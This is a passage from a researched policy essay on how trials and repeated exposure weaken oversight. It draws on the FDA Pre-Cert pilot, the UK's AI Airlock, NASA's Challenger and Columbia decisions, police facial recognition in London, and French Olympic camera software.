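The practical findings were more valuable. The FDA found that examining the company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such checks were particularly useful for novel or higher-risk ones. Even for low-risk devices, the agency needed to do more work to determine which ones it might safely approve on the developer's record alone. The early company reviews also lacked fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

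Pre-Cert left the ordinary rules in place and gave the FDA a clearer idea of what a replacement would need, including which powers to ask Congress for. This supports the learning claim for information and skill, but the agency gained no legal power from the pilot.

### AI Airlock: testing the rules with the makers

In its AI Airlock sandbox, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also works with developers to test medical AI against the current rules, which were written for older devices, and to find where those rules fit badly. The agency chose five technologies for the first round. Healthcare Management's *MHRA trials five AI technologies as part of scheme* notes that selection is not regulatory approval, so a company still has to satisfy the ordinary requirements afterwards.

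A second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). One finding was that devices without guardrails began to perform functions their makers had not designed them for. No regulator has to approve this kind of growth in scope. A note-taking program that starts suggesting diagnoses poses more risk, and officials who look only at its stated purpose may miss the change.

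The Airlock has produced detailed case studies and recommendations, but MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* is not formal guidance. The report includes lessons from an independent evaluation, which is better than relying entirely on the regulator's own view of its programme.

The findings also go to a national commission on regulating AI in health care, launched in September 2025. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the commission's job as advising the agency on a new regulatory framework. A problem found in the Airlock therefore goes from the MHRA to the commission and back before it can lead to a new rule. That gives outside experts a chance to challenge the agency's conclusions, but meanwhile companies will keep selling medical AI under the rules that the Airlock has found inadequate.

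## The Space Shuttle: how known faults came to be accepted

Unlike the FDA, which judges drugs that other organisations make, NASA, the American space agency, ran the Space Shuttle itself, set its safety rules and decided when to waive them. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying how NASA made these decisions, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Two Shuttles broke up in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing all fourteen people on board. Investigators then published an unusually full record of the decisions that came before the accidents.

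### Operational after four flights

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the last of its four test flights ended on 4 July 1982. That day President Reagan announced that the programme's first priority was to become fully operational and offer routine access to space. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes an early plan for a flight every week. In 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew that year had strained its staff and its stock of spare parts.

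Four safe flights were very little evidence. By the formula behind the 3/n rule, the chance of disaster could still have been as high as about 53% per flight. NASA also had evidence from ground tests, but the flights alone couldn't show that the Shuttle was a mature vehicle.

Calling the Shuttle operational weakened oversight directly. Until March 1983, the NASA centres responsible for the Shuttle's parts had to report all flight-critical problems to the programme's managers in Houston. NASA then limited this duty to problems with shared hardware or with the connections between parts. The safety director who proposed the change later said that the old requirements weren't productive in the operational phase. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the booster rockets, lost safety staff while flights became more frequent. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA had apparently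 expected routine flights to need less safety work. California made a similar mistake with driverless cars by letting some reporting duties end just as companies moved from testing to full service.

The new status doesn't explain all of the decline. A panel that looked for hazards to Shuttle crews had met 24 times by 1978 but had effectively stopped work by 1980, before the first flight.

### The booster seals

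Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the heat. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open instead of squeezing it shut as intended. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, calling Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but NASA kept the design.

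| Flight | Damage found afterwards | How managers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring between segments | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Burned rings in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted it, because they predicted at most 0.090 inches of damage and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
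| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two segment joints, and heat had reached a second ring | Called it an acceptable risk |
| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second had lost 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

Managers came to accept a wider range of damage, although the damage itself didn't deepen steadily. The burn from 1981 was the worst anyone ever found on a first ring between segments. Managers first accepted burned rings, then gas leaking past a ring, and they kept flying after a first ring had failed completely. They had ignored the first burn during the test flights, so the habit of accepting damage began before NASA declared the Shuttle operational.

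In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that the second ring between segments might not work as a backup. Its rules required a backup, so an official signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next launch. Managers still counted on the second ring, and it was one of their reasons for accepting the damage of January 1985.

A launch constraint requires NASA to resolve a problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed the constraint of July 1985 and then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's final one. The Rogers Commission found that the programme's managers in Houston and Washington didn't know the constraint existed. Other information was also lost before it reached them. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that cold made leaks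 more likely. By the time the subject reached the top-level review, the briefing had been cut to one page that didn't mention temperature.

One safety check probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested each joint with pressurised air, and NASA raised the pressure in stages to make sure that putty wasn't hiding a bad seal. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Rings between segments were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at both organisations knew about the holes, yet they tried to fix the nozzle seal failure of April 1985 by testing nozzle joints at the higher pressure too.

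Some people had not grown used to the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a similar failure between segments could kill the crew. The next month, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters the full history of the damage and recommended a faster search for a solution, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

### The night before Challenger's launch

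On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint quickly. In a bench test at 100°F, the rubber had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, the engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

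Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. One of its executives told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then recommended launching over the engineers' objections.

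Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". After enough safe returns, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger, which is the clearest sign of weakened oversight in the record.

They couldn't, partly because the group looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious link with temperature. A link appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with seals at 63°F or colder had damage to the seals between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made this comparison.

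The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Challenger took off with its seals at about 31°F. One seal failed, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. Past experience favoured the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle had two of these rockets, and both had to work.

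The 24 safe flights before Challenger could hardly settle the disagreement. NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster if the engineers were right, and almost a 100% chance if the managers were. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have raised the probability that the managers were right only from 50% to 56%. The burned seals should have lowered that probability.

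But managers treated the burned seals as reassuring. The damage on the coldest flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack at all.

Standards had slipped in other parts of the Shuttle programme, but Feynman saw no gradual lowering of them in its flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and the programme investigated the origin of any error found at that stage. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

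### Drift or pressure?

The archives persuaded Vaughan to drop her initial suspicion that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. Waivers, for example, were an ordinary NASA procedure that officials generally followed. An engineering analysis supported each decision to accept damage, and each decision became a precedent for the next. On her account, people at NASA and Thiokol made a disastrous choice largely by following their organisations' rules.

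Charles Perrow, also a sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. The teleconference supports him, since managers overruled engineers who understood the seals and opposed the launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". In Vaughan's favour, Hardy would not go ahead without Thiokol's agreement and asked for it in writing, which suggests he was not determined to launch at any cost.

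Vaughan's account better explains how damaged seals stayed in service for four years, when most of the people involved believed their own analyses, while Perrow's better explains the night before Challenger's last launch, when several engineers no longer believed those analyses.

### Reform, then foam

NASA didn't fly another Shuttle for more than two and a half years. It redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* also describes steps to rely less on the Shuttle for launches, which eased the pressure to fly more often. But the new office had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, who were still funded by the programmes they checked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers gradually undid the reforms. Under pressure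 to save money, NASA gave contractors more responsibility and cut the staff who oversaw them.

Meanwhile, managers were getting used to another fault. Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank, and the design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. On the first flight, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept coming off, but the Shuttles landed safely and technicians repaired the tiles. During the Challenger inquiry, the Shuttle programme's manager cited foam as an example of how well NASA handled risk. NASA later classed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning that they fell within its experience, and treated them as a maintenance problem.

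Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left ramp near the front of the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to check. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without correcting whatever had made the foam come off.

In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long hit a booster and damaged it. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers chose a lower category and let the deadline for an explanation slip until after two more flights. On the second of these, Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, foam hit its wing 82 seconds later, and the Shuttle broke up during re-entry.

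Vaughan's theory fits Columbia better than Challenger. The Board found no record of growing alarm about foam before Columbia's launch like the one engineers had left about Challenger's seals. Schedule pressure mattered for Columbia too, because NASA had committed to delivering a part of the International Space Station by February 2004. The Board agreed with Vaughan, but its agreement is not independent confirmation, because she joined its staff and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents.

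### Experiments with lucky escapes

Accident records can't show whether a lucky escape by itself makes people take more risk, because schedules, budgets and careers were changing at the same time. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this separately from those factors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including students and NASA staff, read about a manager who had skipped some checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, survived a fault by luck in another, and failed because of the same fault in the third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

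Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to operate an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to drive on or stop and wait when a dust storm threatened. Everyone received the same odds that a storm would damage the rover. People who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on and thought it less dangerous.

The experiment isolates the effect of the good news, but participants had no real rover to lose and no colleague arguing for caution. They were also told the odds, so past luck was irrelevant to judging the risk. NASA didn't know the odds of a seal failing, so each safe flight was weak evidence that they were low. Its managers were right to take some reassurance from a safe return, but they took far more than the evidence justified.

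In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious if the description of a near miss stressed how close they had come to harm. Reporting that a seal "nearly failed" rather than "held" may therefore lead to a different decision about the next flight, even if both reports describe the same event.

### Drift without a disaster

Feynman compared flying with burned seals to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison worked only in hindsight, because a player knows that the next shot may be fatal. NASA's staff saw flights with such damage followed by flights without it, on a vehicle that came back with many faults every time. They did halt launches, sometimes for months, when wiring faults or cracked metal parts posed an obvious danger.

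Standards also slipped for the Shuttle's main engines, but without causing a disaster. NASA originally planned to fly an engine for half as long as two test engines had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it let blades run for up to the shortest time after which inspectors had found a crack. Then it stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades. Feynman thought this closely resembled what had happened with the seals. But engineers also redesigned the blades, and no main engine caused the loss of a Shuttle in 135 flights.

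If a cracked blade had destroyed Challenger, investigators would have found that rules had been loosened there too, and the seals might be the example people forgot. The two accidents show how small, reasoned decisions can lead to disaster, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What applies to a public regulator

NASA judged whether each Shuttle launch was safe, but it also needed launches to satisfy its customers and justify its budget. Most public regulators don't run the service they supervise, so they have less to lose by stopping it. Uber before the Tempe crash was more like NASA, since its head of operations was also its safety manager. A state office that has to both promote and supervise AI also resembles NASA, though less closely than Uber did.

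A regulator of AI agents may feel less pressure than NASA did to ignore a warning, but it may also be less likely to receive one. NASA and Thiokol recovered nearly all of the boosters, took them apart and measured the damage to the rings. A regulator depends much more on what companies choose to record and report.

NASA kept adjusting the amount of damage it considered acceptable to fit damage that had already occurred. Any regulator could make the same mistake by looking at the error rate in the first phase of a pilot and then deciding that it was good enough. Utah's agreements with Legion and Nolla set the pass mark in advance, which avoids this problem as long as the state doesn't lower the mark after a disappointing result.

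Mulloy could also waive his own launch constraint without his superiors knowing it existed. Regulators can prevent this fairly easily by having someone outside the AI pilot approve each exception and publishing how many times the same exception has been granted.

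## Police and Olympic camera trials in London and France

Much like NASA, a police force that tests cameras on the public runs the trial, judges the results and wants the technology to succeed. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began testing live facial recognition on these terms in 2016. When France's parliament allowed a different kind of camera software for a limited time in 2023, it tried to separate these roles by providing for an independent committee to evaluate the software.

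Live facial recognition converts each passing face into numerical values and compares them with the values for faces on a police watchlist, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) explains. If two faces are similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Police set the similarity threshold, and a higher one produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

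The French software detects events rather than particular people. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's human rights commission, describes programs that analyse camera images in real time for events that might threaten public safety, such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The law bars facial recognition from the experiment. A false alert in Paris usually means that someone checks a screen unnecessarily, while in London it can lead police to stop an innocent person.

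### Eight verified matches out of 42

The Met used facial recognition ten times in its first three years with the technology, including twice at the Notting Hill Carnival, according to The Register (2019). The force let two academics from the University of Essex watch the last six trials, which ran from June 2018 to February 2019 in Soho, in Romford and at a shopping centre in Stratford.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, counted 42 matches in those six trials. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people and found that 14 had been wrongly matched. Eight of the 42 matches (19%) were verified as correct.

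Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, which slightly overstates the finding, since nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. The sample was also small, so the true share of correct matches could have been from about 10% to 33%. Even so, the human check removed only some of the system's errors and missed most of the rest. Officers stopped 22 people after looking at the matches and believing them, and 14 of those matches were wrong.

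The Met preferred to measure false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned, which came to about one in 1,000. Both figures can be right. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and three of them are on the watchlist. If the system flags two of those three and ten other people, it has wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, but ten of its twelve alerts are wrong.

The report's main objection was to the trials' legality rather than the technology's accuracy. Fussey and Murray thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them and the Met had not properly considered their effect on human rights. They also criticised the trials' design, because the Met was making arrests while it tested the technology. This meant that members of the public could not really decline to take part in the research.

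The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, had similar doubts. MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology* reports that the panel wanted the Met to publish its view of the law before running more trials. In a reply quoted in the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*, the Met accepted that there was "currently no specific legal framework" and said it was keen to have one. It continued the trials in the meantime.

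Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the academics urged the Met to stop testing, and that the Met attacked the findings of the report, which it had commissioned. About six months later, in January 2020, the Met announced that it would start using facial recognition in ordinary police work.

This expansion did not follow the independent evaluation. The Met argued that its own results were good enough, since it estimated that the system would pick out 70% of the wanted people who walked past. But it had set no pass mark or end date before the trials, so the system could not fail them. Officers had shown that they could run the cameras in a busy street, and the Met treated the remaining objections as issues that a policy document could deal with.

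### What the courts objected to

The first court defeat for police facial recognition came in a Welsh case. Fussey and Murray (2023) note that Ed Bridges believed South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The appeal judges found that police had breached privacy rights because there were too few limits on where they could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*. The judges also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not ban the technology, so a force could carry on using it by writing tighter rules and testing for bias.

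The next major case challenged the Met's policy of September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, brought it with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thompson had walked past a camera in central London, and the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* recounts that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints.

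The claimants lost their High Court challenge on 21 April 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the judges rejected the argument that the policy gave officers unlawfully wide discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The claimants planned to appeal.

The difference between the two policies explains why police lost in 2020 and won in 2026 better than the idea that judges had become used to the technology. South Wales Police had left nearly everything to individual officers, while the Met wrote its later policy in light of the *Bridges* ruling. The newer challenge was also narrower. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that its framing left significant questions unanswered, and nobody asked the court to decide whether the Met had fulfilled its duty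 to guard against discrimination.

The *Bridges* case therefore supports the learning claim, but the rules improved because a member of the public sued, which is not how supporters of pilots usually expect learning to happen. The trials had let Fussey and Murray identify the legal weakness a year earlier, when the police could have corrected it for much less than the cost of two court cases.

### Better accuracy and many more faces

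South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year, none of which led to an arrest. That is fewer than one false alert per 250,000 faces, compared with the one in 1,000 that the Met claimed for its trials. Even if every correct alert led to an arrest, only about 1% of alerts were false.

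These are the Met's own figures, but no plausible error in them would cancel so large an improvement. The Met also cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and sex at the thresholds the Met uses. Someone who opposed the technology in 2019 only because it picked out the wrong people ought to have changed their mind by now. But the false-alert figures do not measure how many wanted people the system missed.

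The remaining errors are also uneven by race. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people involved in false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if false alerts affected passers-by at random, eight or more out of ten would be unlikely unless about half of those passers-by were black, and no London borough has a population close to half black. The cause may still be the watchlist rather than the software, because a false match needs a similar face on the list, and black people may be over-represented there. That would be a reason to examine how police compile the list.

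In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) began piloting fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London. The Met normally runs facial recognition from a van, but for this pilot it mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Officers switched them on for 24 operations over six months. The Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and a woman unlawfully at large for over 20 years.

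The arrests are a real benefit. The Met's other claim, that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, is much weaker evidence of a benefit. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months. The Met gave no comparison with similar streets that had no cameras. It also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in places chosen after an unusually bad year tends to fall anyway.

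The Met kept the cameras. In June 2026 it cited the Croydon results when it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by December, and for more of London from 2027 (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). Unlike the 2020 decision, this one was consistent with the results, at least on arrests and false alerts. But nobody outside the force had evaluated the results, and the Met had again not published a threshold for failure.

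Facial recognition that succeeds in one place may not succeed in another. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Met's 2025 rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 144 arrests. Evidently, the station crowds or the rail police's watchlists differed from those in the Met's deployments in a way that affected the results. A force that based its expansion on evidence would want to know why the results differed before it bought more cameras.

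### A law ten years after the first test

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police use of live facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, opened a consultation on one. It told Parliament that the purpose was to create a legal framework that would allow use "at significantly greater scale". Ministers had therefore already decided to expand the technology's use when they asked the public about the rules.

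The government responded on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which promises an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to base each use on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area, follow a statutory code of practice and use only software independently tested for bias. The government had also put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans.

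William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but said it did not explain how police would show that a use was necessary and proportionate, who would judge whether a technology works, or whether the new watchdog would have enough money and staff. On 17 November he was still waiting for ministers to bring the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

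If the bill passes in this form, England and Wales will have stronger legal oversight of police cameras than they had before the first trial, and lawmakers will have learned what to regulate from years of use, criticism and litigation. The campaign group StopWatch argues that police repeatedly introduce this kind of surveillance first and look for a legal justification later. Both accounts are accurate. The delay matters because the Met has already made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024, and any member of Parliament who wants a ban will have to explain what should happen to people like those arrested.

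After the April 2026 judgment, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the question was no longer whether to use live facial recognition but "why we would choose not to", and warned Parliament against over-regulating it. He was openly placing the burden of proof on the technology's opponents, just as it had fallen on opponents of the Challenger launch the night before. He may be right about the benefits, but in 2019 critics were asking the Met to prove its case first.

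It is harder to tell whether the public has grown less willing to object. Rowley cites support from about 80% of Londoners, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,920 adults. A single survey can't distinguish people who got used to the cameras from people who never minded them or who were persuaded by the better accuracy. Campaigners still object. When the Met announced the West End cameras, Carlo called them "an alarming escalation", according to Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End* (2026).

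### France sets an end date

France's experiment had much of what London's lacked. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let police and transport operators apply event-detecting software to images from fixed cameras and drones at large sporting, festive and cultural events. The permission was due to expire on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, let the experiment go ahead in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023).

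The evaluation committee reported mixed findings in early 2025. A deputy who opposed the cameras read some of them out in parliament, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026). The committee had found that the software's performance was hard to assess and varied from one use to another, and that its results for crowd movements were still uncertain and needed improvement. But the committee concluded that the design of the experiment did not infringe civil liberties.

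Two senators, Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, reviewed the experiment that February. According to the Sénat summary of their work, the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The senators leaned towards extending the trial, partly because the Paris police, two transport operators and the city of Cannes found the software useful. Users' approval is weak evidence that the software works, but inconclusive results are a fair reason to run a longer trial.

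Parliament has since tried to extend the experiment three times.

| Law | New end date | Change in scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport security law, 2025 | 2027 | None | Constitutional Council struck out the extension |
| Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 | None | Extension took effect |
| "RIPOST" security law, July 2026 | 2030 | Adds buildings and public places at particular risk | Council upheld most of the law, including the extension |

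The council's objection in April 2025 was procedural and did not concern surveillance. In France, an amendment must have at least an indirect link with the bill it amends. The council found no such link between the Olympic experiment and a bill on transport security, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explained in a later submission to the council. The original permission had already lapsed when the council ruled.

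This is one of the few cases in which an end date took effect against the wishes of the people running the trial. Parliament had voted to continue the trial, but in the wrong bill, so the permission expired by default. If the 2023 law had let the experiment run until someone cancelled it, the same procedural mistake would have had no effect.

The pause gave opponents another chance to object. In December 2025, Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement N° CL7*, proposed deleting the extension from the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, but the committee rejected their amendment. According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, the case for continuing was that the first trial had been too short to judge the software. The speaker supporting the extension noted that it would end before the 2030 Games began, but thought this reasonable because an experiment should not go on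 for ever.

### From events to buildings

Within months the government sought more time through its RIPOST bill, a wide-ranging public order measure that moved the end date to 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the original law covered one-off events, for a few weeks at most. Under RIPOST, officials may now use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation lasts up to three months, and they may renew it for as long as the threat persists.

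La Quadrature du Net campaigns against these cameras, and its prediction that they will become almost permanent may prove wrong. The government can reply that terrorists attack stations and places of worship as well as concerts, and that the software is still not allowed to identify anyone. A trial confined to special events also can't show how the software performs on an ordinary weekday.

But this extension went well beyond what the evaluation supported. The committee's doubts about performance justified testing the software again under similar conditions, and perhaps dropping the uses that had gone badly, but not adding places where it would run for months. There can't have been much new evidence either, because the software had a legal basis for less than six months between the debates on the two extensions. Deputies were still debating the previous one in December 2025, and the Sénat's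 *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) shows senators debating this one on 20 May 2026.

In parliament, Amirshahi, Arrighi and their Green group colleagues tried to keep the end date at 31 December 2027, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. The Socialists proposed the same date. Both groups lost, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 (RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026)).

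Legislators still seemed to be paying attention to the cameras. The left opposed every extension it could, and the council had accepted the basic idea in 2023, before anyone had used the system at the Olympics. But the link between evidence and permission weakened. In 2023 parliament made the experiment temporary so that results would decide its future. Three years later it still called the system an experiment and set an end date, though the results had little visible influence on either choice. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, but it may owe as much to a succession of ministers who each wanted a security law as to any plan. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue its work. If the committee stops, parliament will have less information about the cameras in 2030 than it had in 2025.

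The experiment has also become a model for private surveillance. A separate bill would let shops use software that looks for suspicious movements by customers. According to an Assemblée nationale report, the bill's rapporteur rewrote it to include the safeguards of the 2023 Olympic law and presented it as a continuation of what France had done for the Games. Borrowing those safeguards made the bill stricter, but it also let supporters present a new use, by private companies with a commercial interest in suspecting people, as something the country had already tried.

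Legislators refused to legalise the shop software, at least in the RIPOST law. An amendment to do so reached the joint committee of the two houses, which removed it. Refusing permission has had limited effect in shops. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops are still installing such software, even though France's highest administrative court and its data-protection authority have both found it unlawful.

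## What repeated exposure does to objection, attention and skill

The police camera trials did not show whether Londoners had grown used to facial recognition, but researchers have followed other people for weeks or months as they lived with home cameras, security warnings or medical AI. The results are relevant to different parts of oversight. If people stop objecting to a technology, officials may become less willing to restrict it. Reviewers who stop paying attention will miss its errors, and staff who can no longer do the job themselves will find it harder to switch the technology off.

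### Cameras in ten Finnish homes

In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, researchers installed video cameras with microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged the use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVD players and store loyalty cards. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) covers the first six months of what became a year-long study. Twelve people took part, most in their twenties and half students, according to CNN. They filled in questionnaires every month, and the researchers interviewed them at six and twelve months.

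Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) reports that surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger in all but one of the twelve participants, though a standard scale showed no harm as severe as depression. Their concern levelled off after about three months, and ten of the twelve eventually said they had got used to the lack of privacy.

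But almost everyone had also changed how they lived. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors, and some went to internet cafés so nobody could log their searches. They still minded the cameras recording them naked or having sex. To the researchers' surprise, participants found the computer logging as disturbing as the cameras, partly because it took away the anonymity of their online conversations.

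The researchers think concern levelled off because people had found ways to keep the intrusion tolerable. If so, participants got used to working around the cameras more than to having them there. Even an unplanned social event could upset these new routines. One household left after six months, saying the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable.

A public trial could easily miss this kind of adjustment. If a shopper avoids a street because of its police cameras, the police receive no complaint and the false-alert rate doesn't change. A fall in complaints after three months might mean that people approve of the cameras, no longer notice them or have found another route.

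The sample was very small. Even if the twelve participants were a random sample of willing volunteers, ten of them becoming accustomed would be consistent with a true rate of about 52% to 98% among such people. They had all answered an internet advertisement, and anyone who strongly objected to cameras at home had no reason to apply. This self-selection probably made habituation look more common than it would be among people who had no choice.

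Concern can fall for reasons other than repetition. Participants perceived less threat when the researchers told them who was watching and why. A police force that published its watchlist rules might therefore face fewer objections because it had answered some of them.

People may also misjudge how much surveillance affects them. In a laboratory experiment described by Neuroscience News, 24 people who knew that CCTV cameras were filming them detected faces faster than 30 people in a control group. The difference was almost a second, according to The Psychologist, yet the watched group felt that the cameras hadn't affected their performance. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether the effect fades, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on people's reports that they have got used to a camera.

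### What Wikipedia readers avoided after the Snowden leaks

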